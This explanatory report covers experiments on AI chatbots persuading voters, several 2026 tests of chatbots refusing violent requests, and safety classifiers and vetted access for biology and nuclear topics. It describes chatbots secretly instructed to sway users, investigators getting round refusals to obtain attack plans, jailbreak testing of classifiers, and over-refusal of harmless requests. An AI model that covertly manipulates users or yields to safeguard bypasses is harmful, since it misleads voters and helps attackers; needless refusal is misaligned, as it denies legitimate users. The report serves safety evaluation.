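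Chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made less accurate claims in all three countries. The difference was 22.5 points on a 100-point accuracy scale in the United States but much smaller in Canada and Poland. An AI model rated the claims, so Lin and colleagues checked it for political bias by showing 80 of its US verdicts to a panel of Democrats and Republicans. The panel's average judgment agreed with all 80 verdicts.

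It is unclear whether the American effect lasted. More than a month later, people had kept about a third of any change they showed right after the conversation, but a direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference in candidate preference. The group that had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot was still 3 points more likely to intend to vote for Harris, while intentions to vote for Trump were almost identical in the two groups. The follow-up could easily have missed a real difference because it had fewer participants and a smaller effect to detect.

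The British experiments followed people for longer. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policies and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

### Why a changed opinion is not a vote

The same average shift in voters' support can reflect different numbers of changed votes. Suppose 100 voters rate two candidates on a scale from 0 (certain support for one) to 100 (certain support for the other), and a conversation raises the average by three points. If everyone moved by three points, someone who was at 20 is now at 23 and will still vote the same way, so the conversation may not have changed any votes. If three people moved from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved, it changed three.

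The result depends on how many people start near the middle. People often do on little-discussed policies, but most Americans had firm views on Harris and Trump.

A change of opinion affects an election only if people act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could get British adults to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures.

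The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This suggests that AI might affect elections by getting sympathisers to vote as well as by converting opponents, though signing a petition at the end of a paid survey is much easier than going to a polling station. In the American candidate experiment, a chatbot that praised people's preferred candidate raised their stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points, but in Canada the chatbot had no significant effect overall.

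### A worked example

In a hypothetical electorate of 5 million, where everyone votes, 100,000 people have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Of these, 3% switch from one candidate to the other, and half of the switches last until election day. That makes 100,000 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 1,500 changed votes. Each changed vote takes one from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the margin moves by 3,000 votes, or 0.06 percentage points.

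Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Votes switched | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 0.06 points |
| 7% switch instead of 3% | 3,500 | 0.14 points |
| All the switches last, because people talk to the chatbot just before voting | 3,000 | 0.12 points |
| Only 15% of the switches last | 450 | 0.018 points |
| 2 million people have the conversation | 30,000 | 1.2 points |
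| The rival's chatbot persuades equally well and reaches 90,000 people | 150 net | 0.006 points |

Doubling the number of people reached, the share who switch or the share of switches that last would double the number of votes changed. The number of people reached matters most because it is by far the most uncertain. In the experiments on candidates, the net gain in voting intentions ranged from about 1.4 to 7 points, a fivefold difference, while the number of people reached could be anywhere from a few hundred, as with many covert campaigns, to half the electorate.

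The 3% figure is somewhat generous for an American presidential election. It also rests on the assumption that every persuaded voter had supported the rival. Winning over someone who would otherwise have stayed home moves the margin by one vote instead of two.

In 2020, Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. In an election that size, a shift of 0.06 points would change the result only if the losing candidate was behind by fewer than 3,000 votes. On the original assumptions, a campaign would have had to reach about 393,000 Georgians, or one voter in 13, to reverse Biden's win. It would also have had to know in advance that Georgia would be close, since the same effort in a safe state would not have changed the result.

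### Persuasion in everyday use

Participants in most of these experiments were paid to discuss a political topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the test began.

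For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while one open conversation moved them by 0.49. If the policy had been on a ballot, the researchers estimate that hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

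Low exposure was part of the reason. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly instructed chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and economic news to the service, but 40% still never saw a mention. Exposure was low even though the researchers had chosen a subject that fits easily into conversations about jobs and money, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

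Exposure explains only part of the difference, because even among people who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's. The hidden arguments on basic income had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The comparison is also somewhat biased against hidden persuasion, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old. Among people who could have heard the argument in the previous 24 hours, the effect was about three times the overall figure, but still less than a third of the open conversation's.

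A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people, but the company would also be easier to catch. Even with these restrained instructions, participants rated the secretly instructed chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

### Will enough voters have these conversations?

Sceptics about AI's effect on elections can point to the everyday-use experiment and to how seldom people discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and that about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who do raise politics are probably unusually interested in it and so harder to persuade.

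Campaigns also compete. Vargiu and Nai note that voters outside an experiment see many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them. If both sides use equally good chatbots and reach similar numbers of people, most of the effect cancels out, as in the last row of the table of assumptions.

Those who expect a larger effect point out that chatbot use is already widespread. About half of American adults reported using chatbots, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes some voters in the 2026 midterms who asked AI to research their ballots and even to decide whom to vote for. Campaigns can also contact voters first, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some are experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to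 persuade people.

A small share of conversations can still involve many voters. Someone who has 20 conversations a week with a chatbot has 200 in a ten-week campaign. If 0.51% of conversations concern the election, each person would have about one on average. Requests for a recommendation would be rarer, at about one for every 50 people. Most of these conversations would not be misuse, even if they affected votes, because no one would be deliberately using them to favour one side.

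The greatest danger would come from someone who secretly changed the instructions of a popular chatbot. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. That was easy to notice, but a subtler change might not be. If half of the invented electorate used such a chatbot and 1% of those users changed their vote, the margin would move by 50,000 votes, or one percentage point, far more than in the original example.

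That calculation probably overstates the danger. It assumes the effect is real, though it could be zero, and applies a result about a little-discussed policy to a choice between candidates. Outsiders could also detect the change by regularly asking the chatbot the same political questions. Still, the calculation shows why a tiny effect on each user is not enough to dismiss the risk.

The sceptics have the better evidence about elections so far. Their argument that voters' loyalties are fixed also fits the small American effect, though the Canadian and Polish results show that loyalties are weaker in some countries. Low exposure is a less reliable protection because it depends on habits that are changing quickly.

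### Evidence from actual elections

The candidate experiments recorded how people intended to vote, but nobody checked what they did on election day. Opinion polls can't make up for this, because a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, far too large to detect a shift of 0.06 points.

Ballots are secret, so researchers can confirm only whether participants voted, and only where those records are public. A better test would be for a campaign to offer an openly labelled chatbot in randomly chosen districts and compare vote totals there with those in the other districts. The test would need many districts and enough people willing to talk to the chatbot. If few were willing, that would be useful evidence about how many people such chatbots would reach.

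## Refusals: how often chatbots decline violent requests

A refusal is a reply in which a model declines a request because its developer trained it to. People misusing a chatbot are more likely to notice refusals than any other safeguard. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, for example, and former Boko Haram members recalled refusals as a manageable obstacle. In 2026, three organisations published tests of whether chatbots refuse violent requests, and none of the results was reassuring.

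### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse. If asked about explosives, it writes whatever would be likely to come next on a web page, which might be an answer, another question or an insult.

The developer then writes a policy on what the model should and should not help with. The policy might allow explaining how police investigated a famous bombing but forbid giving instructions for building a bomb. People or other AI models write example conversations that follow the policy, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The examples must include full answers to harmless questions as well as refusals, or the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions a bomb.

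Examples can't cover every request, so developers also use feedback. The model writes several answers to the same request, people or another AI model rate them against the policy, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. After many rounds, the model also refuses requests that resemble the ones it trained on. OpenAI also trains some models to reason about the written policy before they answer.

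Chatbots tend to refuse violent requests, but the same request can get a refusal one day and an answer the next. They refuse less reliably on subjects that their training covered thinly. Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of requests on some other subjects, such as edged weapons. Developers have probably concentrated on the most recognisable threats. Questions about knives are also usually innocent, which makes it harder to train a model to refuse only the dangerous ones.

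Whether a model refuses depends on how a request reads, because the model mostly has only the text of the conversation to judge by. It can't check who is typing or see what they do next, so it is equally likely to refuse a crime novelist and a would-be bomber who send identical messages. In general, a user's stated intent affects how often models comply, even when the technical content of the request is the same. Kevin Walsh, who directs technology audits at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), told an interviewer that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

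### Chatbots and supposed 13-year-olds

In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland who seemed to be planning school shootings, bombings of religious buildings or assassinations. They collected more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, and published the results in March 2026.

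GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the ten chatbots gave help, such as advice on targets or weapons, in more than half of their responses. Perplexity and Meta AI helped almost every time. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, but only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

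These requests should have been among the easiest to refuse, since the users were children who barely hid what they wanted. The failure rate is therefore more worrying than it would be for ambiguous questions. However, the results can't show how chatbots respond to an adult who hides a violent plan.

The test was also fairly small, and Gizmodo described its findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. With about 70 responses per chatbot, a measured rate near 50% could be off by about 12 percentage points by chance. The test can therefore distinguish Perplexity from Claude, but it can't reliably rank chatbots with similar scores.

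Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, IBTimes UK reports. No chatbot suggested violence in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, but the Institute's analysts mostly discussed extremist beliefs, while the testers posing as boys asked about attacks. Character.AI also hosts many characters written by its users, so its result may depend on which one a tester chooses.

### A benchmark of single questions

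Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up. The organization paid for the work itself and published the results in July 2026.

The models refused fully in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the material anyway, which Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance. About a third of all responses gave usable help. Assuming none of the full refusals did, roughly one response in ten neither refused fully nor gave usable help.

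Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese company MiniMax's model close behind. Two models that someone had altered to remove their safety training ranked lowest, and two from the French company Mistral ranked just above them. Developers can evidently train open-weight models to refuse as well as closed ones do, but others can alter the models to remove that training.

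Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because it tested only in English, asked single questions and covered 26 of the 151 terrorist uses it has identified. Persistent users would probably get more help. But models might refuse requests about the other 125 uses either more or less often, so leaving them out doesn't necessarily make the estimate too low.

### The covert government test

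The GAO tried to find out whether a determined user could get a viable attack plan at all. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine malicious uses of commercial AI. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes spring 2026 tests of the four most used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The companies did not know about the tests.

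Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prepared prompts, some of them from academic studies, and all four chatbots refused. The investigators then used methods of bypassing safeguards that the GAO describes as common and did not publish. They planned to stop when they had potentially feasible information or after 24 working hours, and each test took less than 12 hours.

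All four chatbots eventually provided information that the GAO judged to be enough to plan and carry out an attack. Its investigators consulted specialists, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the suggested locations. They did not build or attack anything, and they could not check every step. The GAO called a plan "viable" if someone would probably be able to carry it out, whether or not the attack would achieve its aim.

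GAO investigators ran only one test on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four attempts succeeded, but that would happen about once in every 16 repetitions even if such attempts worked only half the time. The GAO therefore established that the safeguards can fail against a persistent user, but not how often they do. It also withheld which chatbot produced which plan, so readers can't tell from the results which company's safeguards are best.

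### Why the rates can't be compared

| | CCDH and CNN | Tech Against Terrorism | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 10 chatbots | 27 models | 4 chatbots |
| Approach | Supposed 13-year-olds with apparent violent plans | Single questions without follow-up | One persistent attempt per chatbot |
| Grading | Whether responses helped or discouraged the user | Whether the model refused and whether any help was usable | Whether the information was sufficient for an attack |
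| Result | Eight helped in over half of responses | 57% full refusals, usable help in about a third | Viable plans from all four |

The choice of questions could explain the whole difference in this table between December 2025 and July 2026, so the table does not establish that chatbots improved. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests about explosives and 30% of requests about knives. If 80% of a test's questions are about explosives and 20% are about knives, the model refuses 78% of them. If the proportions are reversed, it refuses 42%.

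Refusal rates also depend on how responses are graded and which models are tested. If Tech Against Terrorism had counted every response that opened with a refusal, its refusal rate would have been 72% instead of 57%. Without the two altered models, which complied with nearly everything, the share of full refusals would have been about 61%, assuming each model answered the same number of questions.

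The largest difference is between counting responses and counting attempts. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the GAO's test and judged that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. Yet the investigators got what they wanted. If each response independently had that chance of failing, someone who sent 325 requests would have a 95% chance of getting at least one bad answer. A user might also assemble a plan from answers that each look acceptable. A high refusal rate on single questions is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will stop someone who keeps trying.

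### What the companies replied

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told the GAO that their products had improved since the spring. Several of the companies in the CCDH test also reported changes. These claims are plausible, because a developer can train its next model on failures that testers have found. But a model may learn to refuse those particular requests and still answer similar ones. Brinsa fairly objects that "promises are not reruns", since only repeating the same tests on current models would show how much has changed.

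Representatives of one company reviewed more than 300 of the GAO's prompts. They classified about a third of the replies as harmless answers, a third as refusals and the rest as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. According to FedScoop, Walsh thought this was almost "showing off their safeguards", since the investigators had obtained the dangerous information anyway.

Anthropic replied that it assumes any single protection can fail and therefore uses several layers. This is a sensible design, because other layers can still stop misuse when the chatbot fails to refuse a request. In the GAO's tests, however, the other layers didn't stop the investigators in time. One company suspended their account, but only after the test had ended. SpaceXAI pointed out that its moderation rules differ between types of account, so the result for Grok may not apply to all its users.

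Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports the companies' best objection, which was that the GAO had no control group using a search engine. Without one, nobody can say how much the chatbots added. That is a good reason to doubt estimates of harm, but it doesn't excuse the failure to refuse, because the companies' own policies forbid helping someone plan an attack even if the person could have managed without the chatbot.

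### Compliance is not uplift

A compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests for which a model gives the help requested. It measures what the model writes, whereas uplift also depends on what the person could have done without the model. A chatbot that answers every question by repeating an encyclopaedia could have a compliance rate of 100% and provide almost no uplift. Another might refuse 99 questions in 100 but answer the one an attacker needed answered to proceed. Instructions that sound confident but are wrong could make an attack less likely to succeed.

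Tech Against Terrorism warns against treating a refusal rate as a safety rating, because the severity of the help matters more than how often a model declines. Its grading therefore compares each response with what a web search would easily find. The grades are still based only on the text, because nobody tried to use the answers. A weak model that seldom refuses could also score well because it lacks the information to give useful answers.

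The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to claiming uplift. It says that the information was not new, but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Researchers could test this by giving similar people the same deadline, letting half use a chatbot and the other half only a search engine, and having experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. RAND's 2024 exercise on biological attacks made a similar comparison, but with much older models.

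The benefit of a refusal also depends on what the user does next. Some people will give up, particularly if they are acting on impulse. Others will try another chatbot, and the CCDH results suggest that in late 2025 they would easily have found one that helped. One company can therefore stop its own model from helping and still do little to prevent the attack.

### When models refuse harmless requests

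Models also make the opposite mistake, called over-refusal, when they decline a request that the policy should allow. A novelist may need a convincing scene in which detectives find a bomb. A researcher studying extremist propaganda may want it translated. A parent who finds a disturbing notebook in a teenager's bedroom may ask what its symbols mean and whether the child might be dangerous. All of them have to use words that also appear in malicious requests.

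Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest in 2023 to measure how often chatbots refuse safe questions. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, along with 200 unsafe questions for comparison. One of the safe questions asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused more than a third of the safe questions. In a much larger test the following year, Justin Cui and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

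Developers have since tried to reduce over-refusal. Anthropic acknowledged in March 2024 that its earlier models often refused unnecessarily, and trained the Claude 3 models to do so less. In August 2025, OpenAI described a method called safe completion, which trains the model to give as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. A model trained this way could explain warning signs to the worried parent and suggest whom to contact, without giving details of how to carry out an attack.

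The acceptable level of over-refusal depends on the danger. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests mentioning violence are malicious. A strict model refuses 95% of the malicious requests and 20% of the harmless ones, while a more permissive model refuses 90% and 2%. The strict model stops five more malicious requests but wrongly refuses about 18,000 more harmless ones. That trade-off might be reasonable if the requests could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be much harder to justify for questions about kitchen knives, which a malicious user could answer with a search engine.

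The headline results of the three outside tests count only failures to refuse, so a chatbot that refused everything would have got a perfect score. Pairing each dangerous request with a harmless one on the same subject, as XSTest partly does, would show whether a model had become better at telling them apart or was just refusing more requests of both kinds.

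## Classifiers and vetted access

If a chatbot starts to answer a dangerous question despite its training, a separate program called a safety classifier can still stop the answer. The best-documented classifiers deal with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where a single missed conversation could matter a great deal.

### From a written policy to a score

The developer first writes a policy on what the classifier should block and allow. Anthropic calls its policy a constitution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, a 2025 account of an AI agent and its safeguards, sorts biological content into three classes. Weaponisation covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use content would give someone real help in designing, modifying, growing or releasing an organism that can reproduce, even if that person wants to make a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use content is general science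 that would not enable anyone to do laboratory work.

The classifier is then trained on labelled examples. Real harmful conversations are rare and customers' chats are private, so Anthropic uses artificial conversations. These must include harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones, or the classifier may learn to flag any mention of a virus. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. In summer 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution of its biology classifier, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

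The classifier gives each new conversation a score, say between 0 and 1, and the system acts if the score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a hypothetical classifier might catch 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flag 0.01% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might raise these figures to 95% and 0.1%. A harmless conversation that the classifier flags is called a false positive.

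Developers can set a classifier's threshold according to how many false positives they will tolerate or how many harmful conversations they are willing to miss. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) mostly set the thresholds of Anthropic's classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of the chats in a public collection. OpenAI set the threshold of its first biology check to catch at least 95% of biology-related content and accepted the resulting false positives.

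Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. This margin makes the company more confident of catching harmful requests, and someone who gets slightly past the classifier may still reach only harmless material. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

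When a classifier flags a conversation, the system can block the answer, record the conversation for review, or pass it to a slower, more careful check. Biology questions flagged in Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user usually still gets an answer.

### Making the checks cheaper

Anthropic's first system of this kind used one classifier to read users' requests and another to read the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

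Some harmful answers look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that checks the question and answer together, but it cost 50% more than the older pair of classifiers. To save money, they added a smaller classifier that screened every conversation and passed only suspicious ones to the larger one. For example, if the small classifier costs one unit per conversation and the large one costs three, checking 100 conversations with the large one costs 300 units. Screening all 100 with the small one and passing ten to the large one costs 130.

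The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot already computes while it writes. The first check therefore adds very little computation. The probe averages its scores over recent words, so that one odd word is less likely to trigger it. If the average is too high, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

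In December 2025, Anthropic ran this version alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. The table compares this version with the earlier ones. A "serious failure" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious failures per million test queries | Real queries flagged |
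|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Cunningham and colleagues also emphasise that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the earlier study. In their own comparison, the older design flagged 0.073% of queries, so the improvement is much smaller. The final system also flags more queries than the two versions before it.

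The evidence that the final system is harder to defeat is weaker than the table suggests, because testers found so few failures in either system. They found five in the two-stage system and one in the final system, after about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work. At the two-stage system's failure rate, the expected number in the final system would have been between one and two. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards, that produced detailed answers to all eight questions. The same kind of paid testing had not found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme later found several with substantial effort.

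### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI's 2025 system also has two stages, but its first classifier only determines whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model determines which policy category the answer falls into and whether the user may see it. The system checks users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* adds that a blocked answer triggers an automated review, followed by human review if needed.

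OpenAI published the recall and precision of each stage. Recall is the share of the target content that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on deliberately difficult examples labelled by biology experts. The topic classifier's false positives do little harm because they only lead to a second check, but the reasoning monitor's can deny a user a legitimate answer.

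These checks back up the model's own training. On the hardest prompts, written by testers with relevant doctorates, the model gave a safe reply 87.9% of the time without any monitor. If both monitors worked independently at their measured rates, they would catch about 80% of the unsafe replies, and the unsafe replies that got through would make up about 2.4% of all replies. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different test sets and a method that gets past one layer may also get past the next.

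### The nuclear classifier

A private company can't easily judge which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency's staff spent a year testing Claude and then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company was allowed to see. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and tested it on artificial conversations it had generated, so that the company did not have to show users' chats to the agency.

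The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test conversations, produced no false positives, and labelled 96.2% of all the conversations correctly. Together, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. To show with reasonable confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 harmless examples and get no false positives.

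In real use, the classifier produced false positives. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises many flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test messages from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running, which is modest evidence that it works outside the original test.

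### Why most flags can be wrong

As with deepfake detectors, even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false flags if harmful conversations are rare. The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate *b* (the share of conversations that are harmful), the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*:

correct share = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations, and one in a million is harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second check also catches 95% of the harmful conversations it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

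| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged by the first check | about 10 (9.5 on average) | about 10,000 |
| Flagged by both checks | about 9 | about 100 |

About one flag in 1,000 is correct after the first check, and about one in 12 after the second. A small team could read the remaining 109 conversations in a few days, but 10,000 would take far longer. A single check would need a false-positive rate of about one in a million for half its flags to be correct.

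The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both tend to wrongly flag conversations about anthrax in cattle, the second removes few of those false positives. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well.

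The base rate matters just as much. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the first check alone would produce 950 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so about one flag in 12 would be correct. OpenAI's precision of 64.7% can't be applied to ordinary traffic because its test examples were chosen for difficulty. Both the share of harmful examples and the rate of mistakes were probably much higher than in everyday conversations.

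The acceptable rate of false flags depends on what happens after a flag. In the example, the first check flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations. That rate is tolerable if the user gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, but not if the user loses their account.

### Testing by governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the companies gave them nonpublic access to models and safeguards. The testers found serious weaknesses. The British institute identified seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI says it patched all of them. Anthropic redesigned Claude's safeguards because of one weakness, instead of patching them.

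These results show that outside testing is worth doing, but the testers had unusual expertise and access, so the results don't show how easily an ordinary user could have found the same weaknesses. More recently, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement came after the Amazon report and mainly concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic reported it about its own model, so a report from the government body itself would be better evidence.

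### What the classifier did in the biological cases

In one of Anthropic's five real-world cases of biological research, a classifier blocked every exchange about the virologists' grant application, but their platform then switched to a competitor's model. In another, the classifier limited a researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had looser safeguards because they were too weak to do expert-level biology.

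In both cases, the classifier blocked use of the strongest models but did not end the research. This was still a success in the case of the researcher who moved to weaker models, because the aim is to limit uplift. The classifier's value in the virologists' case depends on whether the competitor's model answered, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

The classifier did not block the grant application that Claude Opus 5 wrote because the project focused on weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The two projects on toxins also went ahead with little interference, which Anthropic describes as "by design". Anthropic built the classifier to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas the users in these projects were trained scientists studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

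A stricter policy could have solved this problem, but a lower threshold would not have, because the existing policy did not call for blocking such work. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of blocked questions by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic gave no detection rates for the old and new versions, so outsiders can't tell whether the change also let more harmful requests through.

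Anthropic concludes from the cases that a classifier can't both allow the benefits of advanced biology and prevent the harm, because it can't reliably tell what an expert user intends. The company now believes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer such capabilities. The first part seems right. A classifier's score, like a refusal, depends only on the text, so no threshold can separate a vaccine researcher from a weapons scientist who sends the same request. Telling them apart requires knowing who is asking. "Only" is a little too strong, since a company could also withhold the capability from everyone, though that would give up the benefits.

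### How vetting works

In 2025, Anthropic said it manually vetted the users it exempted from its classifiers. Its staff checked whether each organisation was legitimate and complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected information. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company, and considers their biosafety and security. Approved users get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons.

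Information security matters because anyone who steals or rents an approved account gets its permissions. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's cases used Claude through unauthorised resellers, who would presumably pay well for an account with fewer restrictions.

Approved users of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 get safeguards suited to their profession. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026), the company enrolled the first life scientists in partnership with the US government, and at first only US organisations could take part. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar arrangement for cybersecurity, in which a model's advanced hacking abilities are offered first to a group of testers and then to more people who defend computer systems.

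Suppose scientists send an AI company 100,000 advanced biology requests a month, and ten of these serve a weapons project. Blocking every request stops those ten but also denies 99,990 legitimate ones. If vetting lets through 90% of the legitimate requests and one of the ten harmful ones, the company denies only about 10,000 legitimate requests. Whether letting the harmful request through is acceptable depends on how much harm it could do.

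### Cost, fairness and blocked research

The strongest objection to these restrictions is that they delay research that protects people. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some scientists doing beneficial work. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The same month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered research projects up to $50,000 in credits, but biologists and chemists still had to use the weaker Opus models. People can die when a vaccine is delayed, and it would be much harder to trace those deaths to a safeguard than to trace deaths from an attack to a chatbot.

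A low overall false-positive rate can hide this problem. Suppose a system flags 5,000 of 10 million conversations, or 0.05%, and 4,000 of those are from biologists, who have 20,000 conversations in total. Biologists would lose one conversation in five, while the average user would hardly notice the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so some unevenness is likely. Developers should publish separate false-positive rates for scientists.

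Vetting also favours large institutions. A university with a biosafety office and a legal department can complete an application more easily than a small laboratory, and an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. Restricting access to US organisations excludes public-health scientists in the countries where many outbreaks begin. It also gives some of them a reason to hide their location, which makes them look suspicious. Gounder's anonymous expert suggested this might have happened in Anthropic's cases.

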